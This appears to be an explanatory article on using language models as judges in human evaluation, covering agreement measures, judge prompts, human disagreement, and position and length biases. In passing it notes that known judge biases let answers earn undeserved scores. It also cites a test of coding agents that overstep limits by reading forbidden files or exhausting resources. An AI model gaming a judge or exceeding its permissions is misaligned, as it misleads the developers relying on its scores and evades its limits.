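# Language models as judges in human evaluation: reliability, reporting and cost

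## What does it mean to let a model do part of a human evaluation?

In human evaluation of language models, people read a model's output and record how good it is. Developers and researchers use these evaluations to compare models and decide which system to release. Since 2023 they have had other language models do a growing share of the grading. A large language model (LLM) judge is a model prompted or trained to grade, label or compare the outputs of language models. Researchers also use the phrase "LLM-as-a-judge" for models that annotate text no model produced, but a checklist in *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) separates that job from grading a model's output directly.

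In *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) analysed 3,334 papers on natural language generation (NLG) from 2020 to 2025. Fewer than 1% of the papers from before 2023 used an LLM judge, compared with 46% in 2025. By then, the share using human evaluation had fallen from 51% to 43%.

### Why open-ended answers need a reader

A program can mark a multiple-choice test because each question has one right letter, but many different texts could serve as a travel blog post or as advice to a tenant, and nobody can list them all beforehand. Older automatic metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE count the words that an output shares with a reference text, which works badly when a good answer uses other words. *G-EVAL* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023) reports that, on a collection of news summaries, the rank correlation between one version of ROUGE and human ratings averaged 0.165,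 where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same order throughout.

Tests with short, checkable answers also miss much of what users care about. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) compared LLaMA-13B, which had no conversational training, with Vicuna-13B, the same model after further training on conversations. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, LLaMA scored 47.0 and Vicuna 52.1. On open-ended questions with a follow-up, which GPT-4 graded out of 10, LLaMA scored 2.61 and Vicuna 6.39. Human readers also often preferred other answers to LLaMA's.

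### The parts of an evaluation, and where a model can enter

A human evaluation has items, a rubric, annotators and an aggregation rule. An item is a request and the output it produced, or two outputs if the task is to compare them. The rubric is a written description of what counts as good. The annotators, who may be crowdworkers, trained raters or subject experts, use the rubric to label the items. The aggregation rule combines their labels into one label per item, and then combines those into a score for the model. An item's reference label is the human label that the evaluators treat as correct.

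*Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 284 conference papers that used human annotators to evaluate longer generated texts. Among papers that reported the figures, the median was 170 items and three annotators. Yes-or-no judgements were the most common format (26% of papers), just ahead of pairwise comparisons and two kinds of rating scale. About 30% of the papers described how disagreements between annotators were settled, most often by majority vote.

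Even short judgements add up to a lot of labour. *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (Faggioli, Dietz and colleagues, 2023) cites a search-engine evaluation in which assessors judged whether each of more than 86,000 documents was relevant to a query. At roughly half a minute per document, the work took over 700 hours and cost about US$15,000.

A model can take over several steps of this procedure. Most obviously, it can score items by applying the rubric in an annotator's place. It can also screen out items that seem to need no human attention, or pre-fill labels that an annotator then accepts, edits or deletes. It can also choose which items people review, for instance by sending them those on which its own labels are least certain. In every case, someone still has to write the rubric and decide what a good answer is.

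### How the practice began

Researchers developed the idea in the first half of 2023. In *Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluation?*, submitted to a conference that January, Chiang and Lee (2023) gave four language models and three English teachers the same instructions and the same 400 short stories, half written by people and half by the older model GPT-2. The teachers and the two strongest models preferred the human stories on all four qualities rated, while the two weaker models showed no clear preference. Rating 200 stories cost US$140 per teacher and less than US$5 with the best model available through a paid interface, yet Chiang and Lee advised using models alongside people, as a cheap check during development. In March, Liu and colleagues posted G-Eval, a method for making GPT-4 fill in an evaluation form. In June, Zheng and colleagues introduced the name "LLM-as-a-judge",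 released two public collections of human preferences, and reported that GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agreed with one another.

### Forms of judging

Zheng and colleagues also set out the three forms of judging that most later work has used. In pairwise comparison, the judge is given a question and two answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. In single-answer grading, it is given one answer and assigns a score, from 1 to 10 in their prompts. In reference-guided grading, the prompt also contains a reference solution, which can be added to either of the other two forms.

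Pairwise comparison suits small differences in quality, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models. For every question, 6 models make 15 pairs and 20 models make 190. Single-answer grading needs only one call per answer, but it may miss fine differences, and absolute scores are likely to shift more than comparisons do when somebody changes the judge model. Li, Dong and colleagues (2024) warn in their survey, *LLMs-as-Judges*, that inferring comparisons from single grades is unreliable, because a judge that gives one answer a 5 and another a 4 may still prefer the second when it sees them side by side. They also describe listwise judging, in which the model ranks a whole set of candidates at once.

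The case for giving the judge a reference is strongest when answers are either right or wrong. In one of Zheng and colleagues' questions, the correct total price of some books is $280. GPT-4 got this right when asked only to solve the problem, but when it graded two answers, $115 and $295, it copied the error in the second and judged $295 correct. On ten mathematics questions, each judged with the answers in both orders, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials. Telling it to solve the problem before grading reduced this to 6, and having it solve the problem in a separate call, then adding that solution to the prompt as a reference, reduced it to 3. Twenty trials of a 2023 model are weak evidence, but a later result on a different kind of task also supports using a reference. *RAVEL* (2026) compared judge scores with ratings by 36 annotators with a background in writing, removing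 parts of the judge's set-up one at a time. A good reference text mattered more than any other part, including the rubric.

### The anatomy of a judge prompt

A judge prompt is an annotator's instruction sheet with a slot for the item. The one below uses single-answer grading with a reference to evaluate a system that advises tenants. A program fills in the slots in curly brackets for each item.

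| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Task | You will read a tenant's question and an answer written by an AI system. Decide whether the answer is correct. |
| Rubric | An answer is correct if it recommends a lawful course of action and makes no false statement about the tenant's rights. Ignore length and tone. |
| Reference | A housing lawyer gave this answer: {reference} |
| Item | Question: {question} Answer to grade: {answer} |
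| Procedure | Compare the answer with the lawyer's, point by point, and note any conflict. |
| Output form | On the last line write one word, CORRECT or INCORRECT. |

The output form is needed because the program that collects the verdicts reads only the last line. The procedure makes the judge write out its comparison before giving a verdict. In G-Eval, the judge model drafts the steps of this procedure itself from the task and the rubric. Removing these steps lowered the average rank correlation with human ratings of summaries only slightly, from 0.514 to 0.500.

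When the rubric uses grades instead of yes or no, Liu and colleagues found that judges tend to give most items the same grade, such as 3 out of 5. To fix this, they weight each possible grade *s* by the probability *p*(*s*) that the model assigns to it and report the sum Σ *p*(*s*) × *s*. A judge that puts 60% on a 3 and 40% on a 4 then yields 3.4, and ties become rare. Such details are part of the measurement, so anyone who publishes judge scores needs to publish the prompt as well.

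The prompt also limits the evidence available to the judge. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes the ordinary LLM judge as a function that takes an output and a supplied context and returns a verdict, with no way to get further evidence. This is adequate for judging much written advice, but not when the verdict depends on whether a program runs or what a website now shows. The survey covers a newer kind of judge that retrieves documents, runs code and checks files before giving a verdict.

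### Three uses of a judge

Scores from an LLM judge can stand in quite different relations to human labels.

The judge may replace human graders. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026), a study of the inner workings of language models, had two grading tasks too large for human annotators. Three graduate students labelled 50 items for each task, and after a statistical test showed that the judges (two Gemini models) matched the students well enough, the judges did the grading. The human labels were used only to check the judges and did not count towards the final scores. According to Yang and colleagues, only 16% of the 2025 papers compared their judge with people.

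People may instead help correct the judge's overall score. The judge labels every item, people label a small portion of the items, and the evaluators use those with both kinds of label, called the calibration set, to estimate the judge's errors and adjust the score. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, work out such a correction for judges that label answers correct or incorrect. A judge may err more on one model's answers than on another's, so *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) asks evaluators to justify using a single calibration set for several models.

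A model can also assist people, who make the final decision on each item. Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024), in *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, had GPT-4 mark suspected errors in translations before professional translators saw them. The system was meant to mark too much rather than too little, because deleting a false mark takes less time than finding a missed error. The translators then edited the marks and gave the score themselves. Their time per passage fell only from 58 to 52 seconds, but they had more than three times as many marked errors in the end.

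Faggioli and colleagues arrange ways of dividing the work between people and models on a scale from purely human judgement, through machine assistance and human verification of machine labels, to full automation. Replacement is at the automated end and assistance is in the middle. Correction does not fit on the scale because it leaves the judge's individual labels unchanged and adjusts only the total.

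### A worked example

Suppose human annotators and an LLM judge have both labelled all 200 answers produced by the tenants' adviser, giving us a calibration set. The humans label 120 answers as correct and 80 as incorrect. The judge labels 108 of the 120 as correct, along with 24 of the 80.

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans say correct | 108 | 12 | 120 |
| Humans say incorrect | 24 | 56 | 80 |
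| Total | 132 | 68 | 200 |

"Humans say" refers to the reference label, which can hide a lot of disagreement among annotators. When Chiang and Lee's three teachers rated the grammar of human-written stories on a five-point scale, all three gave the same rating to only about a fifth of the stories. The example assumes that the annotators have resolved such differences, as Lee and colleagues also assume in their analysis.

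Five quantities follow from the table.

| Quantity | Definition | Value |
|---|---|---|
| True rate | share of all answers that humans call correct | 120/200 = 60% |
| Judge's pass rate | share of all answers that the judge passes | 132/200 = 66% |
| Sensitivity | share of the answers humans call correct that the judge passes | 108/120 = 0.9 |
| Specificity | share of the answers humans call incorrect that the judge fails | 56/80 = 0.7 |
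| Agreement rate | share of all answers on which judge and humans give the same label | (108 + 56)/200 = 82% |

The judge's pass rate is 6 percentage points above the true rate, and this gap is the judge bias. The judge mislabels 36 of the 200 answers, passing 24 bad ones and failing 12 good ones. These errors partly cancel, so the judge passes 12 more answers than are actually good. If it had made 18 errors of each kind, the agreement rate would still be 82% but the bias would be zero, so the agreement rate alone cannot show how far off a model's score is.

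The bias also varies from one model to the next. If *t* is a model's true rate, a judge with this sensitivity and specificity will on average pass a share of 0.9*t* + 0.3(1 − *t*), or 0.3 + 0.6*t*. Lee and colleagues use the same two error rates in an illustration and show that the judge overestimates any model whose true rate is below 75% and underestimates any model above it. A model with a true rate of 90% would get 84%. It would seem to lead the tenants' adviser, which got 66%, by 18 points, when the real lead is 30. This comparison assumes that the judge errs at the same rates on both models.

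## How closely do model judges agree with people?

In the running example, the judge and the humans gave the same label to 82% of the answers from the tenants' adviser. Whether that is good depends on how much agreement chance alone would produce and how often two people would agree on the same answers.

### Measures of agreement

The agreement rate is easy to understand, but it depends on how common each label is. Humans call 60% of the adviser's answers correct, so a judge that passed every answer unread would agree with them 60% of the time. Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement that two raters would reach by handing out labels at random, each at their usual rate. With *o* for the observed agreement rate and *e* for the rate expected by luck,

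κ = (*o* − *e*) / (1 − *e*).

The humans label 60% of answers "correct" and the judge labels 66% "correct". If both labeled at random at these rates, they would agree on "correct" for 0.60 × 0.66 = 39.6% of answers and on "incorrect" for 0.40 × 0.34 = 13.6%, so *e* is 53.2%. Kappa is then (0.82 − 0.532) / (1 − 0.532), or about 0.62, which means the judge achieves 62% of the possible agreement beyond chance. For the judge that labels every answer "correct", *e* is 60%, the same as *o*, so kappa is 0.

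Kappa is hard to interpret when one label is rare. Suppose a second system gets 190 of 200 answers right. Its judge fails 8 of the right answers and catches only 2 of the 10 wrong ones. The agreement rate is 92%, but chance alone would give 90.5%, so kappa is only 0.16. Such cases are common in practice. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a test of whether coding agents overstep their limits, one Gemini judge had a kappa with human annotators of 0.85 on file-reading violations and −0.02 on exhausting the computer's resources, which the agents hardly ever did.

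Researchers therefore often report other measures too. *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026), which grades medical evidence reviews, also reports Gwet's AC1 and macro-F1. Gwet's AC1 has the same form as kappa but uses a much lower estimate of chance agreement when one label dominates. Macro-F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one for each label. To calculate the F1 score for "correct", double the number of answers that both raters call correct, then divide the result by the sum of itself and the number of disagreements. *ClinConsensus* (2026) explains that a judge cannot get a high macro-F1 just by favouring the more common label, because both labels count equally.

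| Measure | Adviser's judge | Judge that passes everything | Second system's judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | 82% | 60% | 92% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.62 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.61 | −0.25 | 0.16 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.91 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.81 | 0.38 | 0.58 |

Some researchers treat low kappas on lopsided data as a quirk of the statistic. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), two annotators rated summaries of court decisions and gave most of them the same high marks. The paper calls kappa uninformative on its own in such conditions and relies on AC2, a relative of AC1, which never fell below 0.93. That is reasonable for measuring whether two raters usually agree. But the second system's judge misses 8 of 10 bad answers, so anyone who wants it to find bad answers should pay more attention to the kappa of 0.16 than to the 0.91. The safest course is to publish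 the four counts behind these measures.

Krippendorff's alpha, in the third row of the table, is 1 − *D*/*E*, where *D* is the observed disagreement and *E* is the disagreement expected after shuffling all the raters' labels together. It works with any number of raters and with missing labels, and on a five-point scale it can count 4 against 5 as a smaller disagreement than 1 against 5. Alpha is also lower when raters use the labels at different rates, which is why the judge that passes everything scores below zero.

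For graded scores, most studies report a correlation. Pearson's measures how close the two sets of scores come to a straight-line relation, and Spearman's does the same with ranks. Kendall's tau is the share of item pairs that the raters put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. None of the three reflects the level of the scores, so a judge that adds a point to every human grade correlates perfectly with the humans. The correlations also tend to be low when the outputs are about equally good, even if the raters never differ by more than a point.

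### The 2023 result

The best-known agreement figure comes from Zheng and colleagues, who had GPT-4 and 58 people, mostly graduate students, compare six models' answers to 80 two-part questions. The people cast about 3,000 votes. When neither judge declared a tie, GPT-4 agreed with a human 85% of the time, and two humans agreed with each other 81% of the time. With ties counted as a third verdict, the figures were 66% for GPT-4 and a human and 63% to 67% for two humans.

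This was a strong result for a judge in 2023, but the wide range of models, from LLaMA-13B to GPT-4 itself, made agreement easier. GPT-4's agreement with people rose from 70% on pairs of models that were close in quality to almost 100% on the most unequal pairs. Somebody who compares two similar systems today should expect agreement nearer 70%, other things being equal. Developers mostly need help with close comparisons, and a judge with high average agreement can still put similar models in the wrong order.

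### Clear and unclear criteria

More recent studies have used stronger judges on a wider range of tasks. Agreement tends to be high when the rubric concerns something plainly present in or absent from the text. *SciIntBench* (Meguimtsop, Pacheco and Acuna, 2026) tested whether models refuse to help with research misconduct, and its judges only had to tell refusal from compliance. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) used judges to check, among other things, whether a model's proposed law was valid. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), judges decided whether a response broke a stated rule. The task was less clear-cut in *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), where raters had to classify what happened to a model's claim after a user disputed it.

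| Study | Human labels | Kappa, judge with humans | Kappa, humans with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meguimtsop and colleagues | 3 annotators, 1,000 responses | 0.86 and 0.87 (two judges) | 0.85 to 0.89 |
| *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* | 5 experts, 135 submissions | 0.82 | 0.82 to 0.91 |
| *EUDAIMONIA* | 6 annotators, 30 responses each | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* | 1 expert on 320 responses, a second on 100 of them | 0.52 | 0.54 |

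In all four studies, the judge agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other, and both kinds of agreement fall as the criterion gets vaguer. The two experts in the last study agreed closely on whether the model had explicitly apologised (kappa 0.91), so they had no general difficulty with the responses.

A judge's agreement with people can also vary within one study. In *KoAGE* (2026), a test of models on new Korean words, Claude Opus 5 graded most of the answers and a human expert checked 150 of the grades. They agreed on 91% of the answers that models gave after seeing only the word, but on 72% of the definitions that models wrote when given the word's usage. In *PsychoSafe* (2026), two people rated 50 refusals of sensitive requests. Judges agreed well with them on whether the response was a refusal and whether it pointed to outside help, but less well on whether it was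 relevant and had a sound basis in psychology. The main judge's scores for psychological basis were on average 0.56 points higher than one person's and 0.94 points higher than the other's. *PsychoSafe* suggests that the people compared the responses with psychological theory in general, while the judge considered only whether they were reasonable given what the user had written. If so, a more precise rubric might improve agreement.

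### Expert work

The most thoroughly checked judge of expert work is probably the grader of HealthBench, a test that OpenAI released in 2025. HealthBench contains 5,000 health conversations with 48,562 criteria written by physicians, and GPT-4.1 decides whether a model's reply meets each criterion. To check the grader, OpenAI collected 60,896 physician grades on 34 criteria that recur across conversations. GPT-4.1 had a macro-F1 of 0.709 against the physicians, and *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) found 0.707 in a repeat of the check on a sample of 3,000 graded replies.

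Model judges seem to agree with physicians roughly as well as physicians agree with one another. In *MeditronFO* (2026), another judge, the open-weight model Gemma-4-31B, reached 0.698 on the full set, while physicians reached 0.672 when each was compared with the others who had graded the same reply. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese version of the test, found the opposite order on a subset of 52 English cases, where its model graders reached 0.667 to 0.674 and physicians reached 0.728 among themselves.

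A judge can agree with physicians here as well as another physician does and still be inaccurate, because physicians often disagree with each other. When two physicians applied the Japanese criteria to the same replies, they agreed on 75.6% of 911 judgements, a kappa of 0.51. Their total scores for a case differed by 0.235 on average, where full marks are 1. Two judges that agree with physicians about equally well can also give different scores. Gemma-4-31B gave one model 11.6 points more than GPT-4.1 did on HealthBench's hard questions, and 6.4 points less on the recurring criteria. *MeditronFO* therefore compares models only under a single grader.

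OpenAI has also tried to automate the grading of professional work. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, collected tasks from 44 occupations and had professionals compare a model's work with a human expert's. Each comparison took more than an hour. On the 220 tasks they released, a grader based on GPT-5 agreed with a professional 65.7% of the time, while two professionals agreed 70.8% of the time. This five-point gap is considerable because the measure gives half credit when only one rater declares a tie, so a grader that called everything a tie would score at least 50%. The grader was weaker on work by OpenAI's more capable models, and it could not reliably grade 12 of the 220 tasks, in some cases because they needed internet access. OpenAI offers it as a cheaper option and still recommends human experts.

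Agreement was lowest in a study of research ideas, whose value nobody can check in advance. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked AI safety researchers to score research proposals written by a model, and used the scores to form 92 pairs in which the researchers clearly preferred one proposal. The best judge, Claude Fable 5, chose the preferred proposal in 60% of pairs, while another researcher would choose it in an estimated 77%. The human figure was 83% on a more common measure, which covers only the 50 pairs where a second researcher had scored both proposals. Most other models performed at about chance, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, which were then among the strongest models on other tests.

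With 92 pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about ten points either way, so these results cannot be used to rank the models. They do suggest that general progress in models has not yet improved this kind of judgement. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions, which implies that it was right on only about 4 of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that on those pairs models give too much weight to how well a proposal answers the question.

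Before discussing the proposals, the researchers agreed with each other an estimated 53% of the time. Agreement rose to 68% after they talked in pairs and revised their scores, counting only preferences they held with strong confidence. Some disagreements turned out to be misreadings. Restricting the set to proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale raised agreement to 77%. *TASTE* therefore consists of the comparisons that experts found easiest, which makes the models' results less impressive. However, a reader of the *TASTE* post on the forum LessWrong objected that neither the researchers nor the models had the resources to form a considered opinion.

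### Human disagreement as a ceiling

Defenders of LLM judges can argue that human labels are noisy and that a judge should not be blamed for failing to predict the noise. Suppose that each annotator's score is the panel's shared opinion plus an independent random error, and let *R* be the correlation between two annotators. A judge that captured the shared opinion perfectly would correlate with each annotator at √*R*, which is only 0.60 if *R* is 0.36. Averaging the scores of *k* annotators cancels some of the noise and gives a reliability of *kR* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*R*). The highest correlation a judge could reach with that average is the square root of its reliability.

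*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) defends the HealthBench grader on the grounds that physicians disagree with each other too often for any grader to match them all. Their own macro-F1 ranges from 0.57 to 0.73 depending on the theme of the conversation. Unresolved disagreement among physicians therefore explains the grader's 0.709 better than a weakness in the model does. This argument is persuasive for the average score. According to the same analysis, however, easy cases dominate that average, and nobody has yet shown how graders perform on the cases that divide physicians.

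The same arithmetic shows that agreeing with people better than they agree with each other is a lower bar than it seems. When two annotators correlate at 0.36, a judge that correlates with each of them at 0.40 beats the human baseline but is still far from the 0.60 that a perfect judge would reach. The bar is even lower if researchers compare the judge with a majority vote and the humans only with one another. In *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), four experts and a judge looked for invented values in long transcripts. The judge's kappa with the experts' majority was 0.71, while the experts' agreement among themselves was 0.40. The paper rightly attributes the difference to the vote, which evens out differences in how strict the experts are. A fairer comparison would also have compared each expert with the majority of the other three.

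However, a judge can be steadier than individual people. For *EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026), 47 business experts spent over 4,000 hours grading six models' answers to 413 management problems, with two experts on each answer. When two experts ranked the same six answers, Kendall's tau between their rankings was 0.34 to 0.43, depending on the method of grading. It was higher between one expert and a DeepSeek judge, at 0.47 to 0.51. But the judge exaggerated the differences between models. On a five-point scale, the gap between the best and worst models' average scores was 1.10 points for the experts and 1.82 for the judge.

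Arnal and colleagues argue that the judge's higher correlation is an artefact of its more spread-out scores. This cannot be the whole explanation, because tau depends only on the order of the answers, which stretching a scale does not change. It seems more likely that the judge ranks the models more consistently from question to question than individual experts do. Arnal and colleagues are more convincing when they say that the judge misses the diversity of expert opinion. This may not matter much for finding out which model is best on average, but it does matter for finding out how far ahead that model is or which answers experts disagree about.

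### Why reliability is not validity

Reliability is how consistently a rater or group of raters gives the same result, and validity is whether the score measures the quality it is said to measure. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) tested two small judges, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, which each scored 300 short answers three times on a scale from 0 to 100. LLaMA gave the same score all three times for 97% of the answers, and Qwen did so for 92%. Yet LLaMA's scores correlated at only 0.28 with the average of nine human annotators, and Qwen's at 0.34. LLaMA's scores were also 23 points too high on average. Noise in the human labels cannot explain this, because pairs of annotators correlated at 0.97 on average. Both models are weak judges by the standards of 2026, so the result is weak evidence of how well the best models judge. It does show that repeating a judge's run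 cannot replace comparing its scores with people's.

Agreement between different judges doesn't prove that their labels are valid either, because judges that share an error will agree on the wrong label. In *NormasTCU* (2026), four people and three models rated how relevant documents were to search queries in Brazilian Portuguese, with each model using two prompts. Kappa was between 0.63 and 0.91 among the models and between 0.55 and 0.73 among the people, but mostly between 0.41 and 0.60 when a model was compared with a person. The models tended to give higher relevance ratings than people did, and the models with the weakest tendency to do so agreed with people most.

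In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.4 to analyse 22 cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Three senior law students and three LLM judges then rated how comprehensive each step of its reasoning was compared with the court's. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.41 among the LLM judges and 0.09 among the students. The LLM judges' rank correlation with the students' average was between 0.16 and 0.33. Raina and colleagues conclude that the LLM judges' ratings are consistent with a pattern that models share, and not with human judgement.

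The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it looks. The students' scores were within one point of each other 87% of the time. Their alpha of 0.09 is low mainly because they gave nearly everything a 4 or a 5, which leaves little variation to agree about. If we treat that alpha as the correlation between two students, the average of all three has a reliability of about 0.23, and even a perfect judge could correlate with it at only about 0.48. The best judge's 0.33 is not so far below that. The judges were not always consistent with each other either, with an alpha of 0.08 on whether the analysis was concise. But all the judges and all the students ranked three prompts in the same order for quality of reasoning. The study gives no good reason to trust the judges' scores for individual cases, but the students' scores were so uniform that it could hardly have shown the judges' scores to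 be valid even if they were.

### The choice of panel

The studies so far compared judges with whichever people they recruited. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, tested how much this choice matters, using SummEval, a collection of 1,600 news summaries written by 16 systems. Three experts and five crowdworkers had rated every summary for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance, following the same instructions. Narayanan had one judge, the open-weight model Qwen2.5-32B, rate them too, and compared its scores with each panel's average.

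| Correlation | Range over the four qualities |
|---|---|
| Judge with experts | 0.43 to 0.61 |
| Judge with crowdworkers | 0.03 to 0.07 |
| Experts with crowdworkers | 0.01 to 0.07 |
| One crowdworker with the other four | 0.61 to 0.63 |

The same scores therefore make the judge look either fairly good or useless, depending on the panel. Using a larger model did not remove this difference. When Narayanan increased the judge's size from half a billion to 32 billion parameters, its average correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, but its correlation with the crowdworkers never exceeded 0.06. The experts' ratings did not predict the crowdworkers' ratings either.

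The crowdworkers agreed with one another, which they would not have done if they had been careless and answered at random. Their average ratings of coherence had a reliability of 0.83, slightly higher than the experts' 0.79, so the usual correction for noisy labels would not have revealed a problem. However, which system had written the summary explained only about 1% of the variation in the crowdworkers' ratings, no more than chance would produce, compared with 18% to 34% for the experts. The crowdworkers' ratings depended more on which news article was being summarised.

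Narayanan does not claim that the experts were right, and the two panels differed in more than expertise. The experts rated in two rounds and saw each other's first scores before the second, whereas the crowdworkers rated once and alone. The comparison also covers only one dataset, partly because few collections publish separate labels from two groups of people for the same items. Narayanan cites a precedent from machine translation, where professional translators and crowdworkers ranked systems quite differently and some automatic metrics matched the professionals more closely.

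Before using a human panel to validate a judge, evaluators can at least check whether the panel's ratings differ between the systems they want to compare. SummEval's crowdworkers would have failed this check, though passing it does not prove that a panel measures quality.

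## What systematic errors do model judges make, and which can be reduced?

Mistakes that favour every model equally largely cancel out when evaluators compare average scores, but a systematic error skews the comparison in one direction. Grading more answers doesn't correct the error and makes the wrong result look more precise. Many of these errors come from features that have little to do with quality, such as which answer the judge reads first. Researchers measure them by changing only that feature and running the judge again. The errors are also a security risk, because someone who knows them can write answers that get undeserved scores.

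### Order of the answers

To check whether answer order affects a pairwise comparison, evaluators run the judge on both orders. A judge that picks whichever answer comes first, instead of the same answer both times, is responding to position rather than content.

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges in this way on MT-Bench, Zheng and colleagues' set of two-part questions. They measured how far each judge's rate of choosing the first slot was from 50%. The gap was 0.4 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.6, 8.3 for GPT-5.4, 12.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 19.2 for the small model Qwen 3 8B. Frontier models generally had smaller gaps, although GPT-5.4's was larger than that of its smaller version (1.3). Norman and colleagues had switched off the built-in reasoning of several models, including GPT-5.4, which may have affected the results. Qwen 3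 8B had a repeat reliability of 0.992 despite its 19.2-point gap, so repeating a run does not expose the problem.

The same judge can behave quite differently on another task. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a gap of only 4.1 points on MT-Bench, but on the news summaries in *BayesJudge* (2026), it chose the second slot in both orders for 794 pairs and the first slot in both orders for one.

Which position a judge favours depends partly on the layout of the prompt. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, had four judges compare summaries of 200 science articles from the Guardian, with no ties allowed. Reversing the order of the summaries changed the winner in 24% to 53% of pairs. When the article came before the summaries, DeepSeek-V3.1 chose the first summary in both orders for 52% of pairs and the second in both orders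 for 1%. When the article came after them, the figures were 7% and 26%. In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favoured the summary next to the article.

Zarei and colleagues suggest that judges choose by position when they cannot tell which summary is better. Their evidence is thin, because the pairs whose verdicts changed were hardly more alike than the others. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides better support. In that study, 13 judges compared six answers to each of 650 questions. The judges were about three times as inconsistent when one model wrote all six answers as when six models of very different ability wrote them. Even Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 did not keep a consistent preference in nearly a quarter of the harder cases.

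The usual remedy for position bias is to run the judge on both orders and count contradictory verdicts as a tie. This removes the advantage of either position, but it doubles the number of judge calls and can leave few verdicts that pick a winner. Among the five judges in *WARP* (2026), tie rates after swapping ranged from 46% for Claude Sonnet 4 to 71% for DeepSeek v3.2. Any slight preference the judge had on those pairs is lost.

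Evaluators can also let the judge declare a tie. In the Guardian experiment, adding only this option made judges less consistent in six of eight settings, partly because they would declare a tie with the summaries in one order and a winner in the other. It worked better when the judge compared the summaries on one criterion at a time and wrote an analysis before each verdict. Zarei and colleagues report that the tie option and written analysis together reduced inconsistency by 44% to 65%, but this is relative to judging by separate criteria, which had made most judges less consistent. Compared with simply asking which summary is better, the full procedure reduced inconsistency by 21% to 66% in seven settings and increased it in the eighth. It also produced a consistent winner in only 9% to 29% of comparisons. Without human labels, evaluators can't tell whether people would also have called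 the other comparisons ties.

### Null tests

A null test gives the judge two answers of equal quality, so any preference is an error that evaluators can detect without human labels. The simplest version uses the same text twice. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (Usami, Hara and colleagues, 2026) calls a preference between identical texts "dark current", after the signal that a light sensor gives in darkness. In its main experiment, two Qwen judges, each with two prompts, were given 102 duplicated answers and never preferred either copy. With 102 trials, the true error rate could still be almost 3%.

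A judge that calls everything a tie would also pass, so Usami and colleagues had the same judges compare each answer with a worse one of similar length. With a neutral prompt, Qwen2.5-32B chose the better answer in 168 of 204 trials. With a stricter prompt, it did so in only 120, because its ties rose from 1 to 67. Its wrong choices fell from 35 to 16, so the stricter prompt could still suit an evaluator who considers a wrong choice much worse than a tie.

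Ties between different texts are harder for a judge to recognise than ties between identical ones. In a smaller experiment, three judges that had called identical texts ties compared 60 pairs of different answers. Both answers in each pair met the same checklist requirements. Llama-3.1-8B stated a preference every time, and for 58 pairs it chose the same position in both orders, which is clearly a position error. Qwen2.5-14B chose the same text in both orders for 27 pairs. Those preferences are harder to interpret, because one text may have been better in a way the checklist did not cover. To avoid this problem, Usami and colleagues also used pairs of small programs that gave the same output for every permitted input. Three newer judges called all 96 of those pairs ties.

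### Length and formatting

A judge may favour a longer answer because it looks more thorough. In the Guardian experiment, the longer summary won 74% of the comparisons that had a winner, although winners were on average only 13 or 14 words longer than losers. Zarei and colleagues then set each summary a target of a tenth of the article's length and had the models rewrite any that missed it by more than 10%. The longer summary then won 57% of the time, and the average gap fell to about one word. The main drawback is the extra drafts, since one model met the target on its first attempt for only 7% of articles. Rewriting can also change the content. Some of the original preference may have been justified, because a longer summary has room for more facts.

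Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdict on MT-Bench (below 0.011 for all 21 judges), whereas the average in the Guardian experiment was about 0.25. GPT-4o-mini was a judge in both studies, so better models cannot explain the whole difference, and the task probably matters a great deal. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tested 15 judges and found that cheap models strongly preferred longer answers, while frontier models did not. Evaluators therefore need to measure the effect for their own judge and task.

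Evaluators can also adjust the scores for length afterwards, without changing the answers. However, *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* shows that comparisons alone cannot establish whether the judge is biased towards long answers or the long answers are better. To tell these apart, evaluators need some trusted labels or control over how the answers appear.

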